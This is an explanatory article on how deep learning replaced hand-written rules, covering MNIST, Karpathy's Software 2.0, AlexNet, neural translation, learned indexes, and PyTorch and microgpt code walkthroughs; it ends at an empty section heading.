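# How deep learning changed the production of AI capabilities: data, compute and short programs in place of hand-written rules

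## Hand-written programs and trained models

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. It belongs to machine learning, the wider family of methods that derive a program's behaviour from data. For most software, a programmer instead works out the steps and writes them in a language such as Python or C++. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) relied on that older method for decades. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), François Chollet dates the dominance of hand-written rules, or symbolic AI, from the 1950s to the late 1980s, and notes that until the 1980s most AI textbooks did not mention learning. Rules worked well for chess, which people can describe exactly, but badly for images, speech and translation, and machine learning began to take over in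 the 1990s.

One small task is enough to compare the two methods. The program receives a scan of a handwritten 3 or 8 and has to name the digit. MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, stores each one as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the program's input is 784 numbers, each between 0 (white) and 1 (black).

### Rules for telling a 3 from an 8

Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) describes conventional programming as breaking a big problem into many small, precisely defined tasks. For telling an 8 from a 3 in an image, the obvious task is to count closed loops, since an 8 has two and a 3 has none. A programmer might treat every pixel above 0.5 as ink, look for white patches completely enclosed by ink, and answer "8" if there are two.

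A program that recognizes digits by counting loops can misread an image with one loop, which may be an 8 whose writer left the top open or a 3 whose lower end curls round to touch the middle. If the programmer treats a gap of two pixels or less as closed, the program reads the open 8s correctly but mistakes some tightly curled 3s for 8s. The program also needs a rule about stroke width, because a faint pen breaks strokes that should join and a thick one fills small loops with ink, and that rule affects the one about gaps. Chollet grants that loop counting does a decent job on digits, but he objects that each new style of handwriting forces a new rule, which has to work alongside all the earlier ones. Nielsen calls the result a "morass of exceptions".

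He also tested a crude rule that compares the overall darkness of an image with the average darkness of each of the ten digits and picks the nearest. It got 22.25% of 10,000 images right, against about 10% for guessing, and he says simple ideas can pass 50% with more work. The baseline was deliberately weak, so it does not show how well a patient rule-writer could do.

### Training a network on the same task

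To train a model, a person supplies examples with the right answers, a network structure and a measure of error. An optimisation procedure then finds numbers for the network that make the error small.

A neural network does simple arithmetic in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate multiplier, adds up the results and one further number (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Nielsen does this with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). To tell 3s from 8s, a middle layer of 30 units could feed a single output unit, where a value near 1 means "8" and a value near 0 means "3". The multipliers and biases are the network's weights, also called parameters. This small network has 23,581 of them, nearly all linking the 784 pixels to the 30 middle units.

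The weights start at random values, so the first answers are worthless. Training improves them by repeating a short loop over the training set, the collection of labelled examples:

1. Predict: run a small batch of images, say ten, through the network.
2. Measure the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. One common choice squares the gap between each output and the right answer and takes the average. An output of 0.3 for an 8 adds 0.49 to the sum, and an output of 0.9 adds only 0.01.
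3. Compute the gradients. The gradient of a weight is how much the loss changes when that weight is nudged. An algorithm called backpropagation works out all 23,581 efficiently.
4. Adjust every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

The loop works because of the arithmetic in step 4. If a weight changes by a small amount Δw, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times Δw. The procedure sets Δw to −η times the gradient, where η is a small positive number called the learning rate, so the loss changes by roughly −η times the gradient squared, which is never positive. The approximation holds only for small steps, and a person has to choose η. When Nielsen set it far too low, at 0.001, one of his digit-recognition networks had reached only 21% accuracy after thirty passes through the data. At 100, which was far too high, another did no better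 than guessing.

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights. The number of wrong answers is unsuitable because a tiny change in one weight usually alters no answer, so the count gives no direction for adjusting that weight.

Nielsen's program for recognizing all ten digits has 74 lines of Python, none of which describes loops or strokes, and uses no neural network library. The network trained on 50,000 images in batches of ten, adjusting its parameters 150,000 times over thirty passes. It classified 91.29% of the test images correctly after one pass and 95.42% at its best. A middle layer of 100 units raised the best result to 96.59%.

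Those scores come from a test set of images not used in training. They measure generalisation, meaning performance on examples outside the training set, which matters because a network with thousands of weights might fit its training images through accidental details. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected the handwriting samples used in MNIST. The 60,000 training images come from 250 people and the 10,000 test images from 250 others. Both groups were half US Census Bureau employees and half high school students, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a network would read the handwriting of six-year-olds, for example.

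People can also train programs other than neural networks. A support vector machine, an older learning method, got 94.35% of the same test images right with its default settings and over 98.5% after tuning, while the record for neural networks in 2013 was 99.79%. On this task, then, most of the gain over crude rules came from learning in general rather than from neural networks in particular. According to Chollet, the advantage of deep learning is that it spares people feature engineering, the work of designing useful measurements by hand. Older methods could apply only one or two transformations to the data, so most problems required this work first. A deep network learns the measurements too, layer by layer.

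### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

In November 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, published an essay called *Software 2.0*. He argued that neural networks were more than another tool for classifying things, and amounted to a new way of writing programs. Software 1.0, in his terms, is code that people write line by line. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, which nobody writes. (He has since added Software 3.0, for language models that people instruct in plain English, as Marton Trencseni's summary (2025) of a later talk explains.)

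The essay's central analogy is between training and compiling. A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into a binary, the file that the machine runs. In Software 2.0, Karpathy wrote, the source code is the dataset plus the network structure, training is the compilation, and the finished network is the binary. Programmers therefore change the program by changing the data. If the digit network keeps mistaking open-topped 8s for 3s, they collect and label more open-topped 8s and train again, rather than writing a rule about gaps. Karpathy expected teams to divide into many people curating datasets and a few maintaining the surrounding conventional code.

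He also listed practical advantages. A typical network performs the same number of operations on every input, so it cannot fall into an endless loop. To make it twice as fast, an engineer can remove half of its channels (parallel units within a layer), retrain it, and accept slightly worse results, whereas doubling the speed of a large C++ program may take a serious redesign. In one of his examples from outside AI, a neural network replaced core components of a database system. It ran up to 70% faster than a well-optimised conventional index and used about a tenth of the memory.

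Karpathy expected software to go this way only where repeated evaluation is possible with little effort and the algorithm is hard to design explicitly. Digit recognition meets both conditions. Calculating sales tax does not, because a programmer can write the rule in one line. Choosing a site for a hospital does not either, because nobody can build the hospital repeatedly and compare the results. In a 2025 passage that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Karpathy restated the condition as verifiability. A system can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each one.

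He named substantial drawbacks in 2017. People find it very hard to tell how a large network works, and he expected people in many fields to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. One reason networks are hard to understand, according to the 2020 blog post *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, is that the number of paths data can take through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers. The digit network has 23,520 paths from pixels to output, and a second middle layer of 30 units would make it 705,600.

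Karpathy also warned that networks can fail silently, for example by absorbing a bias in their training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Test images from the same clinics would have the same ink marks, so the test score would not expose the fault. The last problem Karpathy listed was adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong.

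### Early replies

The engineer Pete Warden backed Karpathy within two days. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quoted him as writing that he saw trained models replacing hand-written programs every day. A reader commented under Warden's post, *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (2017), that they had no examples to train on and would not begin to collect any until the product was in use. Someone in that position needs a hand-written first version, however good a trained second version might be.

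Vicki Boykis, who had worked as a data analyst, made the fullest of these early objections in December 2017. In *Data ex machina* she argued that any data project needs data, code and human judgment, and that Karpathy's account neglected human judgment. She divided building a neural network into six steps: data collection, data cleaning, feature selection, network design, training and evaluation. She wrote that the computer can take over only network design and training.

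Her list is a useful corrective, though two of its entries look misplaced. According to Chollet, deep learning automates feature selection. But network design still took a good deal of human trial and error. Nielsen chose ten output units over four because he tried both and ten worked better. Karpathy also kept a role for people, since he expected most programming to become collecting and cleaning data. Boykis's point about repair is stronger. She asked what happens when nobody understands why a network fails to tell a red traffic light from a green one. Karpathy's remedy is more labelled examples, which may well fix the fault but does not explain it, and so offers little assurance about the next fault.

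### Where the compiler analogy breaks

A compiler must preserve the meaning that the programming language gives to the source code. Two correct compilers may produce different binaries, but the binaries should do the same thing. Training has no such guarantee, partly because the same source can produce different weights.

Some of the variation is deliberate, since training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Nielsen reported the best of three runs for that reason, and told readers to expect somewhat different figures. An engineer can remove this randomness by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The hardware adds further variation. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result, as *Verde* (2025) explains. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) − 1.00 gives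 0, while (1.00 − 1.00) + 0.004 gives 0.004. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums into parallel pieces, and different chips split them differently. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), researchers have found that differences in hardware and compilers can shift results about as much as a change in the starting conditions.

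Engineering can address this part of the problem. A training run with fixed seeds and the right settings is repeatable on one platform, although *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that nobody generally guarantees identical results across GPU types or versions of the training software. *Verde* describes a library that makes different chips perform operations in the same order.

The lack of a specification is harder to fix. A programmer can check a sorting program against an exact definition of sorting, but nobody has an exact definition of what makes an image an 8, which is why people resort to training. The dataset has to serve as both source code and specification, and it leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. For example,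 two digit networks could both score 96%, one by relying on something like loops and the other on the amount of ink at the left edge, and then give different answers on digits written with a thicker pen.

The researchers looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that left the ordinary test score unchanged, then ran stress tests on behaviour that score does not cover. In every application they found evidence of underspecification, with models that seemed equivalent on the ordinary test behaving differently under stress. They advise testing directly for each behaviour that matters. For the digits, that could mean scoring different groups of writers separately, testing on blurred scans, and checking that tilting an 8 slightly does not turn it into a 3. Such tests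 supply part of a specification after the fact, but they catch only the failures that someone thought to look for.

### Data, compute and algorithms

Training turns three inputs into a working model. The data is the set of examples, here 50,000 labelled images. Compute is the arithmetic done during training. The algorithms are the network structure, the loss and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Nielsen summed up his digit experiments with a half-serious inequality for at least some problems: "sophisticated algorithm ≤ simple learning algorithm + good training data". The inequality leaves out compute, perhaps because an ordinary computer in 2015 could train his network in a few minutes.

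For larger models, researchers dispute how much each of the three inputs contributes, because developers have usually increased all three together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The inputs also depend on one another. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, and researchers disagree about whether better data counts as an algorithmic improvement.

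## Vision, speech and translation before and after deep learning

On handwritten digits, a well-tuned support vector machine came within about 1.3 percentage points of the best neural network. The older methods fell much further behind on photographs, speech and whole sentences, which vary far more than digits. By 2010 the best systems were pipelines of separately built stages. People designed the early stages, and some of the later ones learned from data instead of following hand-written rules.

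### Image recognition around 2010

From 2010 the main test in image recognition was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by online workers. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs, roughly 1,000 for each of 1,000 categories, and their systems had to name the objects in new ones. A photograph can show several things but carries only one label, so each system made five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the percentage of images for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

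A team from the University of Oxford entered what it called a conventional pipeline in 2012. According to the team descriptions published by ImageNet (2012), it had four main stages:

1. Describe small patches. The program cut each photograph into many overlapping patches and turned each patch into two lists of numbers, one for its colours and one for its edges. The edge description is called SIFT.
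2. Pool the patches. The program combined them into a single long list for the whole image, known as a Fisher vector. It records how the image's patches differ from the typical patches in 1,024 clusters, which a computer had worked out beforehand from example images.
3. Compress the result, which ran to 270,000 numbers per image according to the Oxford VGG team's slides.
4. Classify. For each category, a linear support vector machine multiplied every number by a trained weight and added up the results. The highest totals became the guesses.

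SIFT, which the computer scientist David Lowe developed, shows how much human design went into the first stage. It measures how steeply, and in which direction, the brightness changes at 16 × 16 points in a patch. It groups the points into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and adds up the changes in each block along eight directions, which gives a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It scales this vector to length 1 to remove the effect of contrast changes, reduces any value above 0.2 to 0.2 to limit the effect of uneven lighting, and scales the vector to length 1 again. Lowe chose 0.2 by experiment, using pictures of the same objects under different lights.

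By 2012 this approach was yielding small gains. A University of Tokyo team combined four kinds of hand-designed features and submitted four ways of adding up the scores, with error rates from 26.2% to 27.0%. Entrants in a separate dog-breed recognition event used more specialised methods. A team from Jena looked for a dog's head by searching for three circles in a triangle, two for the eyes and one for the nose. The team reported that this failed on dark fur, in bad light, and when the head was out of the picture.

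### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet competition. It took in raw pixel values. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) describes eight layers of weights, the first five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, applying the same weights at every position. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it used 34,848 weights for the whole image. A single unit connected to every input value, like those in the digit network, would need 150,528 weights.

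The network had 60 million parameters, most of them in the first of its three fully connected layers. Training followed the same loop as for the digits, with batches of 128 images and about 90 passes through the data, or roughly 840,000 updates. It took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. The network did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team put half of the filters on each.

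To keep such a large network from fitting accidental details of its training images, the team trained it on random crops and mirrored copies of them. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network processes a training image, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

A single network of this kind had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging five of them brought it down to 16.4%. That was 37% lower than the 26.2% error of the best entry from another team, and the Toronto team achieved it using only the supplied data. The figure people usually quote for AlexNet, 15.3%, comes from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger release of ImageNet. An analysis by ImageNet (2013) found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories.

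Most of the figures below come from the contest overview, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The 2014 figure comes from *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, High Scalability's notes on a talk by one of Google's most senior engineers.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners (winner) | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
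| 2011 | Xerox (winner) | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo (runner-up) | Four hand-designed features, Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (winner) | Five convolutional networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (winner) | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |

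Error rates from different years are only roughly comparable, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test images. It had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. The vast majority of entrants in 2013 used convolutional networks. By 2015 the best error rate was about 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for Karpathy, who had taken the test himself.

After training, many of AlexNet's first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, and others to patches of colour. The Oxford team's two hand-designed features measured roughly the same properties, but nobody had programmed AlexNet to detect them.

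People still made many decisions. The team used convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in the image. They replaced the usual S-shaped curve, the function each unit applies to its total, with max(0, x), and in one test a small network then reached a given training error six times faster. They lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky adjusted settings and retrained for about a year, on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The code, which the Computer History Museum and Google released in March 2025, grew out of a program he had already written for training convolutional networks on a smaller set of images.

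### Speech recognition

Speech recognition changed earlier than vision. A conventional recogniser has an acoustic model, which predicts what sound someone is making at each moment, and a language model, which helps assemble the sounds into likely words. Google replaced its acoustic model, a hidden Markov model (an older statistical method for sequences), with a neural network that takes in 150 milliseconds of audio and predicts the sound in the middle 10 milliseconds.

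According to High Scalability's notes, the first version cut word errors by 30% in relative terms, so a recogniser that got 20 words in 100 wrong would now get 14 wrong. Google achieved this gain by replacing one stage and keeping the language model, so a neural network could help a good deal even inside a pipeline.

### Translation

Google Translate started in 2006 as a phrase-based system. In such a system, an alignment model estimates from millions of translated sentence pairs which words correspond to which. A program uses these alignments to extract a table of short phrases with their likely translations, such as "green apple" for the French "pomme verte". Another model scores changes in word order, and a language model scores how natural the result sounds in English. A search program then tries many combinations and picks the one with the best weighted total score. The system translates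 each phrase largely independently of the rest of the sentence.

Google's 2016 neural system put most of this into one network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an eight-layer encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and an eight-layer decoder, which writes the translation one piece at a time. The pieces are whole words or common parts of words, so the system can spell out rare words. A component called attention sets how much weight the decoder gives each part of the source sentence at each step.

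The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the source sentence X and the pieces written so far. The probability of a whole translation Y is the product of these:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

If the network gives the first two pieces of a human translation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the pair has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder, the attention component and the decoder together to make human translations more probable.

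To compare the two systems, Google sampled 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each pair of languages. People fluent in both languages saw the phrase-based, neural and human translations side by side and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.885, the neural system 5.428 and the human translators 5.504. The neural system closed 87% of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translators in that direction, and between 58% and 87% across the six directions tested.

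Wu and colleagues summarise this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the percentages measure how much of the gap to human translators the system closed, not the number of errors. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the shortfall shrank by between 25% and 49%. Neither measure is clearly right, since human translators also averaged only between 4.6 and 5.5, partly because sentences are ambiguous and raters differ. The raters did prefer the neural system in every translation direction, but the test used fairly simple sentences taken out of context, so it provides little evidence about long documents.

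Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, announced that Google now used its new neural system for all of its Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day. They acknowledged that the system still dropped words and mistranslated names in ways no human would. Salim Roukos of IBM said in *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the improvement had so far been smaller than in vision and speech.

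The neural approach required fewer design decisions, as Le and Schuster point out, and it removed much of the code that had joined the separate parts. But counting lines of code would exaggerate how much simpler the system became, because the count leaves out the data, the TensorFlow framework that handles the training arithmetic, and the special chips Google built to make the model fast enough for users. The public English–French set held 36 million sentence pairs, and training on it took about six days on 96 GPUs. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

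### Why training the whole system helped

Suppose a system has two stages. The first turns an input x into features h = f(x; a), and the second turns the features into an answer y = g(h; b), where a and b are adjustable numbers. In the older pipelines, people or a separate procedure settled a, and training adjusted only b to reduce the loss L. End-to-end training adjusts both. It can do so because of the chain rule from calculus:

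∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂h × ∂h/∂a

The right-hand side multiplies the rate at which the loss changes with the features by the rate at which the features change with *a*. Training can therefore use the final error to adjust the first stage as well.

If two dog breeds differ only in coat texture, and SIFT's cap of 0.2 removes most of that difference, the classifier receives nearly identical numbers for both, and no choice of weights will separate them reliably. Someone has to notice the problem and design another feature. In a network like AlexNet, training also adjusts the first-layer filters in response to mistakes on those photographs. Phrase-based translation has a similar problem to SIFT. If the alignment model links the wrong words, the phrase table gets a bad entry, and the later stages can only give it a low score.

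This freedom requires more data and more computation, because there are more adjustable numbers to set. Krizhevsky and his colleagues write that neural networks disappointed people in the 1980s because both were lacking. For some years before 2016, neural translation systems were trained end-to-end but generally did worse than phrase-based systems on the largest datasets, so training the whole system together was not enough to outperform them.

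The results above also do not isolate the effect of joint training. AlexNet differed from the Oxford pipeline in its number of layers, parameters and computations, as well as in how it learned its features. The 30% improvement in speech came without joint training of all the stages. The argument from the chain rule is sound, and joint training probably explains a good part of the gains, but a proper measurement would compare the same network with its early layers frozen and unfrozen.

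The procedure also reduces only the error that someone has chosen to measure. Google's researchers trained their English–French model further to raise its BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation resembles human translations of the same text. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this extra training out of the system they tested on Google's own data.

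### Where people kept writing the rules

These systems still included some hand-written code. At each step, the neural translator's search program keeps several candidate translations, usually 8 to 12, and ranks them by a formula that people wrote. The formula corrects for length and penalises candidates that seem to leave part of the source sentence untranslated. On one development set, the formula raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4.

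In other areas, programmers continued to write the whole program by hand. A payroll program has to apply tax tables and contracts exactly. A model that got 99.9% of payslips right would still get ten wrong each month at a firm with 10,000 employees, and those errors are avoidable because a programmer can write the rules down, as with sales tax. Compilers and databases also have exact specifications, which a model trained on examples would only approximate.

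Companies also kept hand-written rules where they wanted to understand mistakes. Google's search-ranking team hesitated to use a neural network for that reason, according to High Scalability, and accepted one in 2015 after engineers had built debugging tools. The network, RankBrain, became one of hundreds of ranking signals.

### Learned database indexes

Researchers used databases to test how far learning could extend to tasks that require exact answers. An index helps a database find a record without reading all of them. The conventional kind, a B-tree, has levels that each narrow the range of positions in a sorted list until the program reaches the right one.

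Tim Kraska, Jeff Dean and colleagues proposed an alternative in *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017). If the keys are order numbers running from 1,000,001 upwards without gaps, the position of a key is simply the key minus 1,000,000, and no signposts are necessary. Real keys are less regular, but a model can still learn an approximate rule:

position ≈ N × F(key)

Here N is the number of keys and F(key) is the fraction of keys no larger than the one requested. After training, the program runs the model on every stored key and records its largest error. Suppose that error is 100 positions in a list of 100 million. To find a key, the program uses the model to predict a position and then searches the 201 places around it, which takes about 8 comparisons instead of the 27 needed to search the whole list by repeated halving.

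Ordinary code still guarantees the right answer here, and the model only shortens the search. A poor model makes the search slower but does not cause it to return the wrong record. This avoids the main objection to using trained models in a database.

The speed-up of up to 70% that Karpathy cited came from this work and applied to lookups in data that did not change. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus et al., 2020) tested the claim by comparing three learned designs with well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned indexes could beat the conventional ones when the data was sorted, held in memory and unchanging. Updates are harder because inserting one key shifts the position of every key after it, so later designs have to leave gaps or retrain parts of the model. The learned designs tested relied mostly on simple fitted curves, often straight lines, rather than deep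 networks. They support the idea of fitting a program to its data, but they are weak evidence that neural networks will take over databases.

### Karpathy's expectations after 2017

Karpathy's essay came five years after AlexNet and a year after Google's translation launch, so for vision, speech and translation it mostly described what had already happened. He expected the change to spread next to problems where people can easily evaluate the results but cannot easily write down the algorithm. That condition fits the cases above fairly well. It explains why payroll stayed conventional, and why databases use machine learning, where they do, for speed rather than correctness.

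Karpathy's own employer, Tesla, was a harder case, since a car has to combine camera images, judge distances and plan a path, and programmers had written much of that logic in C++. In his 2025 talk on Software 3.0, Karpathy said that the team had deleted C++ code as the networks in Tesla's driver-assistance system grew. For example, a network took over the job of combining images from several cameras and from successive moments. Karpathy ran this work, and his account supports his prediction that networks would replace such code, but it does not establish how much better the cars drove as a result.

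## What a short training script does, and the code it depends on

Nielsen's digit program was 74 lines long because he wrote the network, the gradients and the update rule himself. Programmers now usually get those parts from a framework, a software library that provides network layers, computes gradients and includes code that runs fast on the chip. The sixteen lines below train a network on the same ten digits using PyTorch, a framework that Facebook (now Meta) released publicly in 2017.

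```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
from torchvision import datasets, transforms

data = datasets.MNIST("data", download=True, transform=transforms.ToTensor())
loader = DataLoader(data, batch_size=10, shuffle=True)
model = nn.Sequential(nn.Flatten(), nn.Linear(784, 30), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(30, 10))
loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.1)

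for epoch in range(30):
    for images, labels in loader:
        scores = model(images)
        loss = loss_fn(scores, labels)
        optimizer.zero_grad()
        loss.backward()
        optimizer.step()
```

The four import lines load PyTorch and a companion library, torchvision, which can download common image datasets. The `data` line fetches the 60,000 MNIST training images and turns each into an array of numbers between 0 and 1. The `loader` line supplies them in batches of ten, in a new random order on every pass.

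The `model` line chains the layers together. `Flatten` turns each 28 × 28 grid into a row of 784 numbers, and the first `Linear` layer combines them into 30 totals. `ReLU` replaces negative totals with zero, as AlexNet did. The second `Linear` layer produces ten scores, one for each digit. The two `Linear` layers have 23,860 parameters in total.

`CrossEntropyLoss` first converts the ten scores z₀ to z₉ into probabilities that add up to 1, using a formula known as softmax:

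pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉))

The loss for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the right digit. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 2.303 when p is 0.1. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits therefore starts with a loss of about 2.303.

The `optimizer` line sets up stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to adjust the parameters after each small batch, with a learning rate of 0.1. The two `for` lines run through all the data thirty times in batches. The last five lines are the training loop described earlier. They predict, measure the loss, clear the gradients left over from the previous batch, compute new ones, and subtract from each parameter 0.1 times its gradient. With ten images per batch, the script makes 6,000 adjustments in each pass and 180,000 in total.

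Only one word of the script, `MNIST`, is specific to handwriting. If the programmer changes it to `FashionMNIST`, a dataset of small clothing pictures in the same format, the script trains a clothing classifier.

### Arrays, layers and chip code

PyTorch stores numbers in arrays called tensors. To apply the first `Linear` layer to a batch, it multiplies a 10 × 784 array by a 784 × 30 array, which takes 235,200 multiplications. Plain Python would do these one at a time, with a lot of bookkeeping for each. PyTorch instead uses a kernel, a routine compiled for a particular kind of chip, to do many of them at once. Adding `.to("cuda")` to the model and to each batch moves the arrays to an Nvidia GPU. PyTorch then uses its GPU kernels, so the programmer does not have to write any code for the chip.

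A layer consists of a formula, its weights and a rule for choosing their starting values. If every weight in the digit network started at the same value, all 30 middle units would compute the same total and receive the same gradient, so they would stay identical throughout training and the layer would be no better than a single unit. PyTorch avoids this by drawing the starting values at random from a range that depends on the layer's size.

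Some layers also have to work differently during training and afterwards. Dropout, which AlexNet used, should switch units off only during training. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns training mode off, and a programmer who forgets to call it will get noisier predictions and no error message.

### Automatic differentiation

The line `loss.backward()` replaces most of the mathematics in Nielsen's program. It uses automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients of whatever calculation the program has just run, so the programmer writes only the forward calculation.

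Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026), a guide to a tiny language model of the same name, explains automatic differentiation with two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3. The program computes c = a·b and then L = c + a, recording which values went into each result and how sensitive the result is to each of them. This record is called the computation graph.

| Step | Result | Inputs | Change in the result per unit change in each input |
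|---|---|---|---|
| c = a·b | 6 | a, b | 3 for a (the value of b), 2 for b (the value of a) |
| L = c + a | 8 | c, a | 1 for c, 1 for a |

The backward pass goes through the table from the bottom row to the top. All gradients start at 0 except that of L.

1. The gradient of L is 1, because L changes one for one with itself.
2. L has the inputs c and a. The program multiplies each sensitivity by the gradient of L and adds the product to that input's gradient. Both c and a now have a gradient of 1 × 1 = 1.
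3. The value c has the inputs a and b. The program adds 3 × 1 = 3 to the gradient of a, which brings it to 4, and 2 × 1 = 2 to the gradient of b.

The final gradients are 4 for a and 2 for b. The gradient of a has two parts because a affects L both directly and through c. Raising a from 2 to 2.001 adds 0.001 to L directly and 0.003 through c, so L rises by 0.004, from 8 to 8.004, which is four times the change in a. If the program overwrote the gradient of a in step 3 instead of adding to it, the gradient would be 3, and training would adjust a by the wrong amount.

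A program may use c in several later calculations, and the backward pass has to collect the contributions from all of them before it passes anything back to a and b. Karpathy's code therefore sorts the graph first, so that the pass reaches each value only after every result that depends on it.

The main advantage of the backward pass is that it finds every gradient at once. A programmer could estimate gradients by changing one parameter slightly at a time and rerunning the network, but for the digit network that would take 23,861 runs per batch. A backward pass usually takes only a few times as long as a forward pass. It uses extra memory because the sensitivities depend on intermediate values (the 3 in the first row is the value of b), which the program has to keep until the backward pass has used them.

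PyTorch gives the same answers, 4 and 2, for this example. Each call of `backward()` adds to the stored gradients, so the script has to clear them with `zero_grad()`. Without that line the script would still run, but each update would use the sum of all the gradients since the start of training.

### A language model in 200 lines

Karpathy's microgpt trains a small language model and generates text with it in a single file of 200 lines of Python. It imports only three modules that come with Python, so Karpathy had to write the automatic differentiation, the network and the optimiser himself.

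The dataset is a list of 32,033 first names. The model reads and predicts tokens, the units of text a language model works with. Here there are 27 tokens: the 26 lower-case letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. The model has 4,192 parameters. Of these, 1,120 are in the tables that convert tokens and positions into lists of 16 numbers and convert the model's final output into a score for each possible next token. The attention component, which lets the model use earlier letters in the name, has 1,024, and a small two-layer network that processes attention's output has 2,048.

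At each training step the program takes one name, predicts each letter from those before it, averages the values of −ln p, and runs the backward pass. It then updates the parameters with an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Leaving out a small correction for the early steps, the update is:

change = −(learning rate) × m / (√v + ε)

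The tiny number ε only prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient stays at g, m is about g and √v is about |g|, so the parameter moves by about one learning rate per step, whatever the size of g. Parameters with steady gradients of 0.001 and 10 therefore move at about the same speed, whereas plain gradient descent would move the second 10,000 times as far.

Over 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss falls from around 3.3 to around 2.37. The starting figure is ln 27, the loss from giving all 27 tokens equal probability. A loss of 2.37 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 11 tokens. Since the run uses fewer than a thirtieth of the names, nearly every name is new to the model when the program computes its loss, so the fall reflects learned patterns more than memorised names. The trained model then generates invented names such as "kamon", "vialan"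 and "karia".

Karpathy writes of the 200 lines that "Everything else is just efficiency". This is fair as a description of the algorithm, but a useful model would not be possible without that efficiency. A reader commenting on Karpathy's *microgpt* code replaced its one-number-at-a-time arithmetic with array operations and hand-derived gradient formulas, and reported a speed-up of about 250 times. A GPU was slower than the CPU in this reader's tests, because starting each GPU routine took longer than multiplying such small arrays.

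One of Karpathy's other models has 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 38 billion tokens. Microgpt processes about 7,000 tokens in its minute of training. If training time grows in proportion to both parameters and tokens, a rough estimate is that microgpt's code would need between four and five million years to train the larger model. Its actual training took about 33 hours on eight GPUs.

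### From microgpt to large training libraries

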